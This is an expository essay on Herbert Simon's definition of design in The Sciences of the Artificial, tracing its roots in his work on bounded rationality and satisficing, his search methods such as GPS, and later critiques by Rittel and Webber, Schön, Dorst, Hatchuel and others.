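# Herbert Simon's definition of design

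## Where the definition came from and what it says, 1947 to 1969

Herbert Simon defined design in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, which MIT Press published in 1969. He said that people design when they devise a course of action meant to turn an existing situation into a preferred one. This need not involve making an object, so doctors, managers and lawmakers can be designers as well as engineers.

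Simon (1916–2001) trained as a political scientist and spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on organizations, economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. He won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for research on how organizations make decisions. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), opens with the economist Alfred Marshall's claim that economics is a psychological science.

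### A science of things that could have been otherwise

The definition grew out of a problem Simon met in the 1940s while studying public administration. Writers on the subject advised managers to follow principles such as dividing work by specialty, arranging staff in a hierarchy, and limiting the number of people who report to any one superior. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), based on his doctoral thesis, Simon complained that these principles were like proverbs, because for almost every one he could find an equally plausible principle that recommended the opposite.

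Whether a science could do better was unclear. Simon wrote in the same book that administration is rather like acting, in that a good actor knows the part and plays it, and parts differ greatly in content. An organization's form depends on its surroundings and on what people want from it, so it would be different if either changed. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) calls phenomena of this kind "artificial" and contrasts their contingency with the necessity of natural law. A city, for example, could have organized its parks department in some other way. Some people doubted that such phenomena belong to science, because a description of something purposeful easily becomes a prescription. Simon was more concerned with how anyone could make empirical statements about systems that would have been quite different in different circumstances.

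Simon based his theory of administration on the limits of human rationality. In a central passage of *Administrative Behavior*, quoted in Simonsen's (1994) lecture note *Herbert A. Simon*, he wrote that without those limits administrative theory "would be barren". It would consist of one precept, to choose the available alternative that achieves your goals most completely. Economists had in effect already written that theory. Their "economic man" chooses so well that his behavior shows an observer what the environment demands but nothing about his mind. Actual administrators fall short of him in three ways. They know only some of the consequences of each choice, they cannot fully anticipate how they will value future results, and they think of only a few of the possible alternatives. Investigators can observe these shortfalls, so a theory of administration based on them can be tested.

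Bounded rationality is choice by an agent whose knowledge and computing power are too limited to find the best option. Simon treated it more formally in a 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where he built properties of the choosing organism into the definition of rational behavior. He argued that an animal's top speed limits what it can choose to do, and that limits on how much it can compute may do the same.

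Simon already used the verb "design" in the 1947 passage. He wrote that the limits of rationality are not static, since they depend on the organization around the person who decides. The task of administration is "so to design this environment" that the person's decisions come as close to rationality as is practicable. Two decades later he took up designing as a subject of its own. MIT had invited him to give the Karl Taylor Compton lectures in the spring of 1968, and he used them to state his thesis about the artificial in general form. By then he had run into the same problem in economics and in the psychology of thinking. He had also begun to suspect that it explained why engineering and other professions had so much trouble finding a theoretical content distinct from that of the sciences they draw on. Compton had been a distinguished engineering educator, so Simon thought it fitting to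 finish with the engineering curriculum. The lectures became the first three chapters of the 1969 book. A 1962 essay on complexity became the fourth because, according to Furcy's (1999) summary of that edition, Simon regarded artificiality and complexity as inseparable.

### The definition and the complaint behind it

The definition appears in the lecture on design. Simon remarks that engineering is not the only profession whose members design. "Everyone designs," he writes, "who devises courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones." In his view, making a material object takes fundamentally the same kind of thinking as prescribing remedies for a sick patient, drawing up a company's sales plan or working out a state's welfare policy.

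Simon kept the sentence unchanged through all three editions. *Design in the Decision-Making Process* (Alexander, 1982) quotes it from page 55 of the first edition. *three quotes from clever people*, a web page of quotations, quotes the paragraph, including its examples, from page 129 of the second edition (1981). In the third edition (1996), the sentence is on page 111. This fits Simon's account that in 1981 he limited his changes in the original chapters to blatant errors, a few outdated facts and some transitional paragraphs.

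Simon's definition was part of a complaint about professional education. Carroll, in *Dimensions of Participation in Simon's Design* (2006), recounts from the first edition that for most of the twentieth century, schools of engineering and medicine had sought academic respectability as "applied science". They embraced natural science and played down design, which reminded them of crafts, construction work and cookbook instructions. Simon did not want to bring back the old trade-school teaching, however. According to Groce, a computer scientist who has reviewed the book, Simon's position was that it is a mistake to produce chemical engineers who know no chemistry, and also a mistake to have a curriculum that never considers how to design a distillation column.

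Simon had made a version of the argument about business schools in a 1967 article, a year before the lectures. As Rousseau (2012) recounts in *Designing a Better Business School*, Simon described a school with one foot in practice and the other in the sciences, and said its problem was only half solved. The full solution needed an "explicit, abstract, intellectual theory of the processes of synthesis and design", which teachers could teach the way they teach the laws of chemistry. Simon wrote that the prospects for such a theory were exceedingly good, but that he had no room to explain why. The Compton lectures supplied much of what the article left out.

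This helps explain why Simon defined design so broadly. If he had defined it as making objects, his complaint would have applied to engineering and architecture but hardly to medicine or business. Defining it as an activity that all the professions share let him argue that they had all dropped the same thing from their teaching, and that one body of theory might restore it. The second claim is much bolder than the first. A doctor and a sales manager may both devise courses of action without there being much to teach them in common, and the definition alone does not establish whether there is.

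Carroll credits the first edition with helping to start large curricular revisions from the later 1970s on. He also thinks the split between academic programs and the professions is still widely evident. In 2012, Rousseau found critics making much the same charge against business schools that Simon had made in 1967.

### The wording, clause by clause

"Everyone designs who" makes design something a person does. *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007), a work of cognitive design research, also reads the sentence as naming a type of cognitive activity, not a status that belongs to engineers or architects. Strictly, Simon says only that devising such courses of action is sufficient for designing, so perhaps other people design too. But it is reasonable to treat the sentence as a full definition, since elsewhere in the book he describes the designer in general as concerned with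 how things ought to be "in order to attain goals, and to function".

"Devises" covers planning and leaves out execution. A doctor who writes a prescription has designed a treatment; the pharmacist who fills it and the patient who takes the pills carry the treatment out. Alexander, an urban planner, used the definition to pick out a neglected stage of policy-making, the one in which people come up with the alternatives. He looked at American policy on Vietnam, the search for a site for a third London airport and a University of Wisconsin task force on budget cuts. The London commission listed 78 feasible sites and formally evaluated five. In all three cases informal judgments had narrowed the field well before formal evaluation began, and in Alexander's view they had eliminated what hindsight shows to be the best choice. Three cases cannot support a general rule, as he concedes. They do illustrate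 how much people can decide while they are still only devising. (Simon's verb is probably wider than Alexander's stage, because Simon counted the evaluation of designs as part of what a designer should learn.)

Simon's definition refers to "courses of action", so what a designer devises need not be an object. Alexander compares Simon's sentence with a more usual definition by the design theorist Bruce Archer, for whom designing means conceiving and describing a proposed "system, artifact or aggregation of artefacts". Under Simon's definition, a bridge qualifies because building it is one way to get people across a river, and a ferry timetable would qualify for the same reason.

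Because Simon wrote "aimed at", a plan counts as design if it is intended to improve a situation, whether or not it succeeds. A sales plan that drives customers away is still a design. A landslide that happens to dam a stream and give a village a reservoir is not, because nobody intended it. The phrase also makes design narrower than the artificial. Simon says human beings synthesize artificial things "though not always or usually with full forethought", and he counts corn and cattle among them. Generations of farmers shaped those species to human purposes, mostly without a plan.

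Taken literally, Simon's phrase "changing existing situations" excludes plans to keep things as they are, such as a schedule for maintaining a dike. The obvious fix is to count what would happen without the plan, in this case a flood, as part of the existing situation. Simon's medical example fits the literal wording because the patient is already sick.

"Preferred" means better than the existing situation, not necessarily the best possible. This suits an agent of bounded rationality and leaves room for satisficing, Simon's term for searching until an option is good enough. The word also does not specify who must prefer the new situation. The patient presumably wants to get well, but a sales plan serves a company whose customers might prefer not to buy, and a welfare policy affects taxpayers and recipients who may want different things from it. A swindler's scheme fits the definition as well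 as a doctor's prescription does. Later critics emphasized this gap, and Simon himself returned to it.

### The artifact between two environments

If design covers prescriptions and policies as well as bridges, its products have no material in common, so a science of design needs another way to describe them. Simon proposed describing an artifact, meaning anything shaped to serve a purpose, as a meeting point between two environments. The inner environment is the artifact's own substance and organization, and the outer environment is the surroundings in which it has to work. The artifact serves its purpose when the two suit each other.

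Simon's main example is the clock. Its purpose is to tell time, and its inner environment might be gears driven by a spring or a weight. Whether it tells time also depends on where it is. A sundial works better in Phoenix than in Boston and is useless during the Arctic winter. Eighteenth-century navigators needed a clock that kept accurate time on a rolling, pitching ship so that they could find their longitude. The ship's chronometer met this need, but it had delicate properties that a clock on a mantel at home can do without.

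An observer can often ignore one side. Someone who knows that a firm maximizes profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax, without knowing how anyone in the firm reaches decisions. Different insides can also do the same job. Simon's example is a device that counts to one thousand, which needs at least a thousand distinct states. It could use a wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc, which has 1,080 positions, or ten on–off switches, which have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 settings. A person who sees only the count cannot tell which is inside.

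This convenience brings back the difficulty about the actor. If a well-adapted thing does whatever its surroundings require, watching it reveals the surroundings. Simon replies that adaptation is never perfect, because every inner environment has to obey natural law. Otherwise, he says, designing would be the same as wishing. In ordinary service, a bridge is a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and we learn the physical properties of its materials only when someone overloads it. An electric motor that has to reverse direction quickly looks like any other adequate motor until it is required to reverse faster than it can. Then its behavior depends partly on the task and partly on its construction.

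This extends the 1947 argument about administrators to any artifact, and it gave Simon an empirical subject. The useful observations come when a system is under strain and fails to do what an observer would expect from its goal and surroundings. Simon notes that such failures reveal mainly the internal features that were limiting performance, so overloading a bridge reveals a lot about the parts that gave way and much less about the rest. The method still reveals a good deal about human beings. Groce points out that Simon went on to study people this way, using experiments to find the limits of human thinking without first having to know how the brain is built.

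The two environments do not by themselves separate artifacts from organisms. Simon acknowledges that a theory of the bird divides in the same way as a theory of the airplane. To distinguish artifacts, he also needed the facts that humans synthesize them and habitually discuss them, especially while designing, in terms of what they ought to be.

### "Ought" and "is"

The word "ought" again raises the question of whether design can be studied scientifically. Simon held that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is", so facts alone cannot establish that anybody should want a particular outcome. He called this the "pristine empiricist's position" and referred readers to *Administrative Behavior*, where he had divided the premises of a decision into value premises, which concern what ought to be, "however certain", and factual premises, which concern what is, "however conjectural". Simonsen reproduces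 Simon's example of a park foreman who chooses among cutting grass, planting, mending roads and cleaning up. Legislation and social custom supply the values, which are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation. The facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. Cutting grass in the wrong order is a demonstrable mistake about facts, but whether the city should care so much about tidy lawns is a question of values.

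The separation allows a scientist to study goal-seeking systems without adopting their goals. The scientist treats the goal as a fact about the system, such as that a firm seeks profit or that a clock is for telling time. The scientist can then ask what the system will do in given surroundings and where it will fall short, and can test the answers. An economist, for example, can predict how a firm will respond to a sales tax without endorsing the pursuit of profit. Simon cited as a precedent "Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology", a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow that helped found cybernetics, the study of control through feedback.

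The same separation makes most of a designer's "oughts" conditional. An engineer who says that a ship's clock ought to be immune to rolling means that it has to be if it is to give the longitude, which is a factual claim that could be refuted on a sea voyage. Similarly, an expert on welfare policy can advise a lawmaker on which measure would probably reduce poverty most at a given cost. But the expert cannot work out from the facts whether to reduce poverty or how much of other people's money to spend on it, so somebody has to bring those preferences to the design.

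## How Simon turned the definition into a method

In the rest of the lecture, which is chapter 5 in the later editions, Simon argued that designers rely on methods that people can write down and teach. He began with the easier case, in which the designer only has to choose among known options. He then took up the case in which the designer also has to find the options.

### Choosing among given options

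Mathematicians and economists had already worked out how to choose among given options, and Simon borrowed their scheme. It has four parts: the actions the designer controls, the conditions the designer cannot change, the constraints an acceptable outcome must meet, and a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes that people prefer. The conditions represent the outer environment and the actions the inner one. The designer solves the problem by finding the action that produces the highest-scoring outcome within the constraints.

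Simon's example is the diet problem, in which a shopper looks for the cheapest mix of foods that meets certain nutritional needs. (In his version the shopper also refuses to eat rutabaga more than once a week.) Here is a constructed version with two foods:

| | Cost | Protein | Vitamins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portion of bread | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One portion of beans | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total needed | | 24 | 6 |

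Bread alone meets both needs with 12 portions, at a cost of 12. Beans alone take 6 portions, since fewer would supply too few vitamins, and also cost 12. The cheapest diet is 3 portions of each, which supplies exactly what the shopper needs for 9. No diet can cost less, because each food's cost equals a quarter of its protein plus half of its vitamins, so any diet with at least 24 protein and 6 vitamins costs at least 24/4 + 6/2 = 9. Linear programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems, provides similar arguments even for thousands of foods. As Simon wrote in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), once someone has fixed the goal and defined "nutritionally adequate", there is only one rational solution.

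This is also a way of reasoning about what somebody *should* do, though that is less obvious. Logicians had noticed that commands do not follow the same logic as statements. If a drawer contains a needle and thread, it follows that it contains a needle or thread, but someone who asks for a needle and thread will not be happy with only one of them. Puzzles like this led some logicians to construct special logics for "ought" and "should". Simon replied that designers do not need one. They can consider all the possible worlds that fit the conditions and constraints, find the one with the highest utility, and see what they do in that world. In the cheapest world where the shopper eats adequately, the shopper buys three portions of each food. This is an ordinary statement with an ordinary proof, and anyone who wants that world can use it to decide what to buy. Similarly, the person who asks for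 a needle and thread ranks a world with both above a world with only one.

The utility function now contains the "should", as the value premises did in Simon's 1947 account of decisions. If two people in a household disagree about how much taste matters compared with cost, linear programming can find the best diet for each, but it can't determine which of the two diets to buy.

### When the best option is out of reach

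Chess fits the same scheme in principle. A player could score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, follow every possible line of play to its end, and then work backward to choose the current move, assuming that each player always makes the best move. This would take something like 10<sup>120</sup> computations, which Simon thought no computer would ever manage.

Drawing on research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and by his own laboratory, Simon reported that strong chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before making a move. They recognize familiar patterns of pieces, examine a few plausible moves, and stop when they find one that is good enough. Chess programs, which now beat every human champion, also don't follow every line to its end.

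Satisficing means stopping at a solution that is "good enough". In the diet problem, a satisficer might accept any adequate diet that costs 10 or less. Starting from 12 portions of bread, she could swap 3 of them for 1 portion of beans, which keeps the protein at 24 and lowers the cost to 11. A second swap leaves 6 portions of bread and 2 of beans, at a cost of 10, and she stops. One more swap would have given her the cheapest diet, so satisficing is a poor policy in a problem this small. Simon agreed that nobody sensible would satisfice if optimizing were just as easy, but he thought designers rarely have that choice.

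For Simon, a designer can also satisfice by simplifying the problem until its best solution is easy to compute. He had worked with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on a rule for setting a factory's production level from one period to the next. They treated costs as a quadratic function, though they did not believe real costs were quadratic, because this reduced the computation and meant that the factory needed only average forecasts of its sales. They hoped that the best decision for the simplified factory would be a good decision for the real one.

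An economist could object that satisficing is just optimizing with the effort of search taken into account. Suppose that options are equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each one examined takes 0.005 off the final result. The best policy is to keep looking until an option scores at least 0.9, because from there another look would bring an average gain of only (1 − 0.9)²/2 = 0.005. A satisficer whose standard was 0.9 would behave the same way. Simon accepted that satisficing can be described like this, but said that the problem had changed from describing the best solution to devising a practicable procedure for making reasonable choices. In the example, the economist has to know in advance how the scores are distributed. A designer facing a new kind of problem usually doesn't know this, so in practice the standard has to come from somewhere else, such as experience with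 similar problems.

### The traveling salesman

Simon's other example of a problem too big to optimize has held up less well. In the traveling-salesman problem, a salesman must find the shortest route through every city on a list. Nobody can find it by trying all the routes, because their number grows as the factorial of the number of cities. Simon said that no known algorithm could solve the problem for, say, fifty cities with a tolerable amount of computing.

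However, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, had already found the shortest tour of 49 American cities. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Road Trips*, they needed only a few weeks and did the calculations by hand. Simon's remark probably dates from the 1968 lectures, because he changed little in this chapter in 1981. It was roughly fair in 1968, since the record of 49 cities stood until 1970, when Michael Held and Richard Karp solved a problem with 57. But Martin Grötschel solved one with 120 cities in 1977, and Manfred Padberg and Giovanni Rinaldi reached 532 in 1987, so the 1996 edition repeated a figure that had been less than a tenth of the record for almost a decade. The number of possible tours in the largest road-map problem solved by 2025, described in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking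 tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

Part of Simon's reasoning fails along with the figure. He wrote that a searcher who comes across the best option early cannot recognize it as the best without seeing all the others, but in the diet problem a line of arithmetic rules out every cost below 9. Dantzig and his colleagues used linear programming to find a similar lower limit for tours. They let the salesman travel along fractions of roads, which makes the problem much easier and gives a length that no real tour can beat. They then added restrictions that every real tour satisfies, which raised the limit until it equaled the length of a tour they had already found. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, in *On the solution of traveling salesman problems* (1998), called this approach the only known tool for problems with more than several hundred cities. A huge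 number of options therefore doesn't prove that the best one cannot be found.

The practical case for satisficing still holds, because a nearly optimal solution can be found long before the best one is proved. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* records that Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, found a tour of the Korean bars within an hour of receiving the data. It was less than 0.1 percent longer than the shortest tour, a difference of under four hours on a walk of 178 days. He found the shortest tour the next day, but nobody knew it was the shortest until the team proved it. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

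### What satisficing costs

Satisficing can be quick even when there are far too many options to list. Simon compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with. The time this takes depends on how common sharp needles are and hardly at all on the size of the stack. If 1 option in 100 is acceptable, a searcher who draws at random needs about 100 draws on average, whether there are a million options or a trillion. If a higher standard makes only 1 in 1,000 acceptable, the average rises to about 1,000.

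The time it takes to find an acceptable option stays the same as the haystack grows only if acceptable options stay equally common. If someone doubles the stack by adding only hay, the search takes twice as long. Acceptable options can also be extremely rare, especially when many parts of a design all have to be right. Suppose a design needs ten features, and a random choice gets each one right one time in ten, independently of the others. Only one design in ten billion is then acceptable, so drawing at random is impractical. The designer needs a way to tell which changes lead toward an acceptable design.

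### Finding options by removing differences

Simon's main example of such a search was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program he wrote in the late 1950s with Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw. It uses means-ends analysis, which means finding a difference between the present and the desired state and then choosing an action that reduces it. The program works as follows:

1. Compare the present state with the desired state and pick out a difference.
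2. Look up that kind of difference in a table, which lists the actions that can reduce it.
3. Check whether one of those actions is possible now. If it isn't, make it a new goal to reach a state in which it is.
4. Carry out the action, compare again, and continue until no differences remain.

Newell and Simon illustrated the third step with an everyday example. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where he wants them to be is distance, and a car reduces distance, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so his next goal is to get the shop to install one.

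The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* takes an example from logic. GPS has to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". For this problem the table needs only two rows:

| Difference | Action |
|---|---|
| Parts in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| Wrong connecting word | Replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q" |

Swapping the two sides of the "and" gives "if not P then Q, and R". Replacing the "if" with an "or" gives "P or Q, and R". Swapping the two sides of the "or" gives the desired formula, "Q or P, and R". GPS put this sequence together from actions in the table rather than choosing it from options it was given, much as a designer puts together a plan that did not exist before.

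Simon thought that this kind of search doesn't need a special logic either. At each point GPS only has to select which action to try next, and whether the result matches the goal is a question of fact. But the search does depend on an assumption about the world, which is that if a separate action removes each difference between the present and desired states, carrying out all the actions will produce the desired state. Simon pointed out that this is valid only where the effects of the actions are sufficiently independent. They are in the logic problem, because changing the order of the parts doesn't change the connecting words.

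### When actions interfere

Giving aspirin to a patient with a headache and a stomach ulcer may relieve the headache but make the ulcer worse. The effects of a needle and thread also do not simply add up, because neither is much use without the other.

A puzzle with three toy blocks shows how this defeats a program. Block C is on top of block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The program has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. University of Illinois course notes go through the two obvious orders and show that, in both, achieving the second goal undoes the first. If the program puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, it has to take the pile apart to get A out from the bottom.

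Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, worked out what STRIPS, a later program based on means-ends analysis, does with this puzzle. STRIPS clears A, puts A on B, clears B again, puts B on C, and puts A on B a second time. This takes five actions, but three are enough: clear A, put B on C, and put A on B. The shorter plan starts on the first goal, achieves the second, and then finishes the first. STRIPS could not find this plan because it worked on one goal at a time.

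Interference only wastes effort here, but in other cases it can make a goal unreachable. Tate mentions the problem of swapping the values in two computer registers, which are small storage locations. If a program copies the first value into the second register, it erases the second value before moving it. The program can avoid this by first saving the second value in a third register, but a search that only looks for actions that reduce a difference would not choose that step, because saving the value does not itself reduce a difference.

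Tate kept the assumption that goals do not interact, which lets a program work on one goal at a time. He called it a very powerful heuristic and noted that programs generally need to consider only a few of the possible ways of mixing the steps. His own program, INTERPLAN, started with the assumption and used each failure to work out what to change. In the blocks puzzle, it tried both orders, identified the step that had undone earlier work, moved that step forward, and found the three-action plan in about two seconds.

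Simon wrote that actions in the real world often have side effects, so designers cannot just put together partial solutions and have to search for combinations that work. He advised them to keep several partial plans going and to put more effort into whichever looked most promising. His example was Marvin Manheim's method for choosing a highway's route. The planner first looks for broad bands of land that might contain a good route, then for locations within the better bands, and works out detailed designs only for the most promising locations. At each stage the planner weighs the expected cost of the highway against the cost of further design work.

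### Generating and testing

Designers can also deal with interference by generating a design with some of the requirements in mind, testing it against the others, and trying again if it fails. The tests catch side effects that the designers ignored while generating the design. An architect might draw the outline and windows of a house first and then check whether the necessary rooms fit inside, or arrange the rooms first and then check whether they produce an acceptable exterior. Simon described these as designing a house from the outside in and from the inside out.

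The order affects which house a satisficer builds, because the search stops at the first one that passes. It would affect only the amount of work for someone who could find the single best house. In the food example, the shopper who started with bread stopped at 6 portions of bread and 2 of beans. A shopper with the same needs and standard who starts with 6 portions of beans and replaces them one at a time with bread will stop at 2 of bread and 4 of beans, which also costs 10. Simon suggested that much of what people call style in architecture comes about this way. Two architects could agree completely on what makes a house satisfactory and still build recognizably different houses because they work in a different order.

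### Stating the problem

The difficulty of a search also depends on the problem's representation, the form in which the designer states it. Simon illustrated this with a game called number scrabble. Nine cards numbered 1 to 9 lie face up, and two players take turns picking one. The first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this awkward because they have to keep adding up their own cards and their opponent's.

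Now arrange the numbers in a square:

| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | **5** | **7** |
| **8** | **1** | **6** |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. So number scrabble is tic-tac-toe, and anyone who plays one well can play the other. Suppose that a player holds 2, 6 and 8 and the opponent has taken 5. It takes some arithmetic to see that either 7 or 1 will now win and that the opponent cannot block both. On the square, the player has three corners with two open lines between them, which many children would recognize at once. The rules and the possible moves are the same, but the player can now see what used to require calculation.

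Simon considered the idea that solving any problem means restating it until the answer is obvious, though he allowed that this might be an exaggeration. He also admitted that nobody had yet classified the ways in which people represent problems, let alone explained how to find a good one. The programmers of GPS chose its representation, giving it the terms for describing a state, the kinds of difference to look for and the table of actions. Even then, it worked only on well-defined problems such as logic proofs and puzzles. In number scrabble, whoever thinks of the magic square has done most of the work before the search begins. Simon's critics would argue that in real design problems this work is the hard part, and that often nobody can finish it before starting on a solution.

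## Objections to the definition and Simon's revisions, 1973 to 2022

### Problems that nobody can state in advance

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, made that case in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as poverty and street crime. Someone who wants to reduce poverty first has to decide what causes it. The remedy is jobs if the cause is a weak economy, but schooling if the cause is a lack of skills. Choosing an explanation partly determines the solution, so planners can't state the problem neutrally before they start searching. They also can't tell when they have finished, since they could always do more, and they can't experiment freely, because a city that builds a freeway to see how it works can't easily undo it.

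Simon took up much the same difficulty that year in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, a paper that the design researcher Dorst (2006) examines closely in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*. For Simon, a well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal, the moves and everything she may learn along the way, she has accurate information about the outside world, and all of this takes a practical amount of computation. Hardly any real problem meets these conditions. Even chess, which looks well structured move by move, does not meet them over a whole game.

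Simon nonetheless saw no need for a different kind of theory. In his example, an architect talks with a client about a house, and the goals are still very incomplete when they finish. The architect fills in the rest from memory, and at any moment is working on a smaller problem with familiar tests. Simon wrote that the original problem "soon converts itself through evocation from memory into a well-structured problem".

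Dorst replies that the example doesn't show this and that Simon has merely restated his assumption. If the architect's memory converts the problem, two architects with different memories will end up working on different problems, and a theory of design has to describe the designer as well as the task. Simon also argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, so both probably need the same methods. Dorst is right that this doesn't follow, because two kinds of problem can need different methods even if no exact boundary separates them.

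Donald Schön, a philosopher who taught at MIT, objected in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that Simon's methods apply only to well-formed problems that somebody has already extracted from practice, as Galle recounts in *Foundational and instrumental design theory* (2011). Schön thought Simon had left out the most important part of professional work. He placed the problems people care about most in a "swampy lowland" of confusing messes, away from the "high, hard ground" where technical methods work.

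Schön's best-known case is a conversation between an architecture student, Petra, and her teacher, Quist. Petra can't fit a school to a sloping site. Quist tells her to impose a geometry on the slope, even an arbitrary one, and see what follows. As he sketches, he finds out what he wants at the same time as how to get it. He discovers spaces that neither of them had planned, and a gallery that Petra had treated as minor becomes a main part of the design.

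Schön's chapter "The Design Process", in *Varieties of Thinking* (Howard, 1990), applies the idea to social policy. Suppose an old person who is blind needs help from several agencies. Someone who calls the services "fragmented" will find it obvious that they should be brought together, like the pieces of a broken bowl. This will not be obvious to someone who describes the same agencies as having matured and become independent. Simon compared search to finding a way through a maze. Schön objects that a maze runner discovers paths that are already there, whereas a designer's attempts can change the maze.

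Another of Schön's criticisms is less convincing, because Simon had already allowed for the kind of side effect Schön describes. Schön points out that foods in Simon's diet problem simply add up, while a doctor who gives a heart patient both digitalis and diuretics has to watch the patient's potassium.

In a 2001 study, Dorst and Nigel Cross asked nine experienced industrial designers to design a litter system for trains. The designers developed the problem and the solution together, going back and forth until the two matched, rather than settling the problem first. Dorst concludes that researchers can't assume a fixed "design problem" at any point in the process. He suggests describing design as resolving conflicts between requirements that are each valid but can't be combined as they stand. For example, an object might have to be present at one moment and take up no room at another, which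 is roughly the conflict a folding bed resolves.

Simon could accept much of this. He conceded in the 1973 paper that "much problem-solving effort is directed at structuring problems". His definition is also less open to the objection than his method, because it mentions an existing situation and a preferred one but not a problem. Petra's slope is an existing situation whether or not anyone has stated what is wrong with it. Ball and Christensen (2019) contend that designers turn ill-defined problems into good solutions by choosing their strategies carefully, so even messy design work may involve methods that people can study.

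### Options that do not exist yet

The French management researcher Hatchuel (2001) argued in *Towards Design Theory and Expandable Rationality* that design includes problem solving but can't be reduced to it. He compared two ways a group of friends could spend a Saturday night: looking for a good film in town or having a party. As Dorst retells the example, looking for a film is problem solving and planning a party is design.

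The friends know what a film is, but they have no standard model of what a party should be, and their idea of one may expand as they plan. They may have to run small trials to find out what they need to learn. They also have to work out how to make decisions together, because how people deal with one another is part of what they are designing.

Hatchuel and Weil (2003), in *A New Approach of Innovative Design*, developed a formal theory that separates concepts from knowledge. In their theory, a concept describes something the designer doesn't yet know to be possible or impossible, such as "a party for people who hate parties". The designer adds features to the concept, and learns more where existing knowledge isn't enough, until she knows how to carry it out.

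A defender of Simon can reply that search also produces things nobody has listed. GPS did this with sequences of actions, and a search through kinds of music, food and guests could produce a party unlike any other. Simon's 1973 paper also discusses solvers who bring in knowledge from outside the original problem statement. Choosing a film and planning a party may also differ only in degree, since friends who dislike every film in town may start inventing something else to do.

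Still, a search has to start with some vocabulary. GPS could combine the actions in its table but couldn't add a new kind of action to it. Friends who consider every combination of music, food and living room will never reach the idea of holding the party on a night train. Hatchuel has a good objection to any theory that treats the vocabulary as given. The objection is weaker against Simon's definition, because both groups of friends are devising a course of action and so are designing. If anything, the definition is flawed because it doesn't distinguish between them.

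### Burglaries, pies and familiar trips

Planning a burglary is also design by Simon's definition. This is a weak objection, since a burglar who studies locks and guards' shifts is doing the same kind of planning as a security consultant, and "design" need not be a compliment. Simon's definition doesn't require the result to be optimal. Ralph and Wand (2009), in *A Proposal for a Formal Definition of the Design Concept*, criticize some definitions for this requirement because it confuses design with good design.

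Trivial cases are more awkward for a definition as broad as Simon's. In *The Philosophy of Design*, Parsons (2016) criticizes two definitions of similar breadth. The design theorist Victor Papanek counted baking a pie and cleaning out a desk drawer as design, and for Henry Petroski, who writes about engineering, even a shell counts as designed once somebody picks it up to scoop water. Parsons replies that people ordinarily distinguish design from baking and cleaning, and that a definition should explain the distinction. He suspects that some writers stretch the word to make design seem important, which he thinks is a poor strategy because hearing that design includes tidying a desk won't make anyone more interested in it. He works toward a narrower definition, in which designing means intentionally creating plans for a new kind of thing.

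Simon's verb "devises" already excludes some trivial cases. A commuter who takes the usual train to work isn't devising anything. Schön, who had a broad conception of design, also excluded routine work that involves almost no decisions, such as ringing up purchases. Ralph and Wand similarly note that putting books back where they belong is organizing but need not be design. "Devises" also separates an architect from the construction crew, which is the distinction Parsons wanted the word "plans" to make.

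The remaining disagreement is about novelty. A doctor who prescribes a standard antibiotic for a common infection doesn't create plans for a new kind of thing, yet prescribing remedies for a sick patient is one of Simon's examples of design. Simon has a reasonable defense, because he was proposing a category for teaching and research rather than describing how people use the word. Botanists similarly count cucumbers as fruit, but they have theories that apply to cucumbers and apples alike, so Simon's defense depends on whether his theory of design fits most of what he calls design.

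Galle notes that Simon begins with a very broad definition but soon treats design as a matter of satisfying constraints and sometimes maximizing a score. Galle worked for years on computer methods of this kind and gradually lost faith in them. He had to specify a problem almost completely before searching for solutions, which contradicted his own experience and studies of designers. He accepts that the methods work well for some specialized tasks, such as laying out integrated circuits, but considers Simon's general science of design a dead end.

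That is partly one researcher's experience, and Galle's summary fits the diet problem better than it fits Simon's remarks on search and style. But even a satisficing search needs a way to describe the options and a test for accepting one. The definition therefore covers plenty of work that Simon's 1969 theory does little to explain, including Quist's sketching and the friends' party.

One could also narrow the definition and still keep Simon's "courses of action". *Developing plans of use* treats using an artifact as carrying out a plan, and designing as developing that plan for the user. Someone who designs a ticket machine, for instance, designs the steps a passenger takes to buy a ticket. This works well for engineering, but it would exclude a doctor who prescribes rest.

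### Who prefers the new situation?

Huppatz (2015), in *Revisiting Herbert Simon's 'Science of Design'*, charges that Simon's "logic of design" represses judgment, intuition, experience and social interaction, and that this has profoundly affected research and practice. The word "preferred" in Simon's definition offers a way to test the charge. Simon's 1969 scheme takes preferences as given, in the form of a utility function. Rittel and Webber had argued that people judge the solution to a wicked problem as good or bad according to their own interests and values. If so, arguing over preferences may be most of the work of designing a policy, and it takes place before Simon's method begins.

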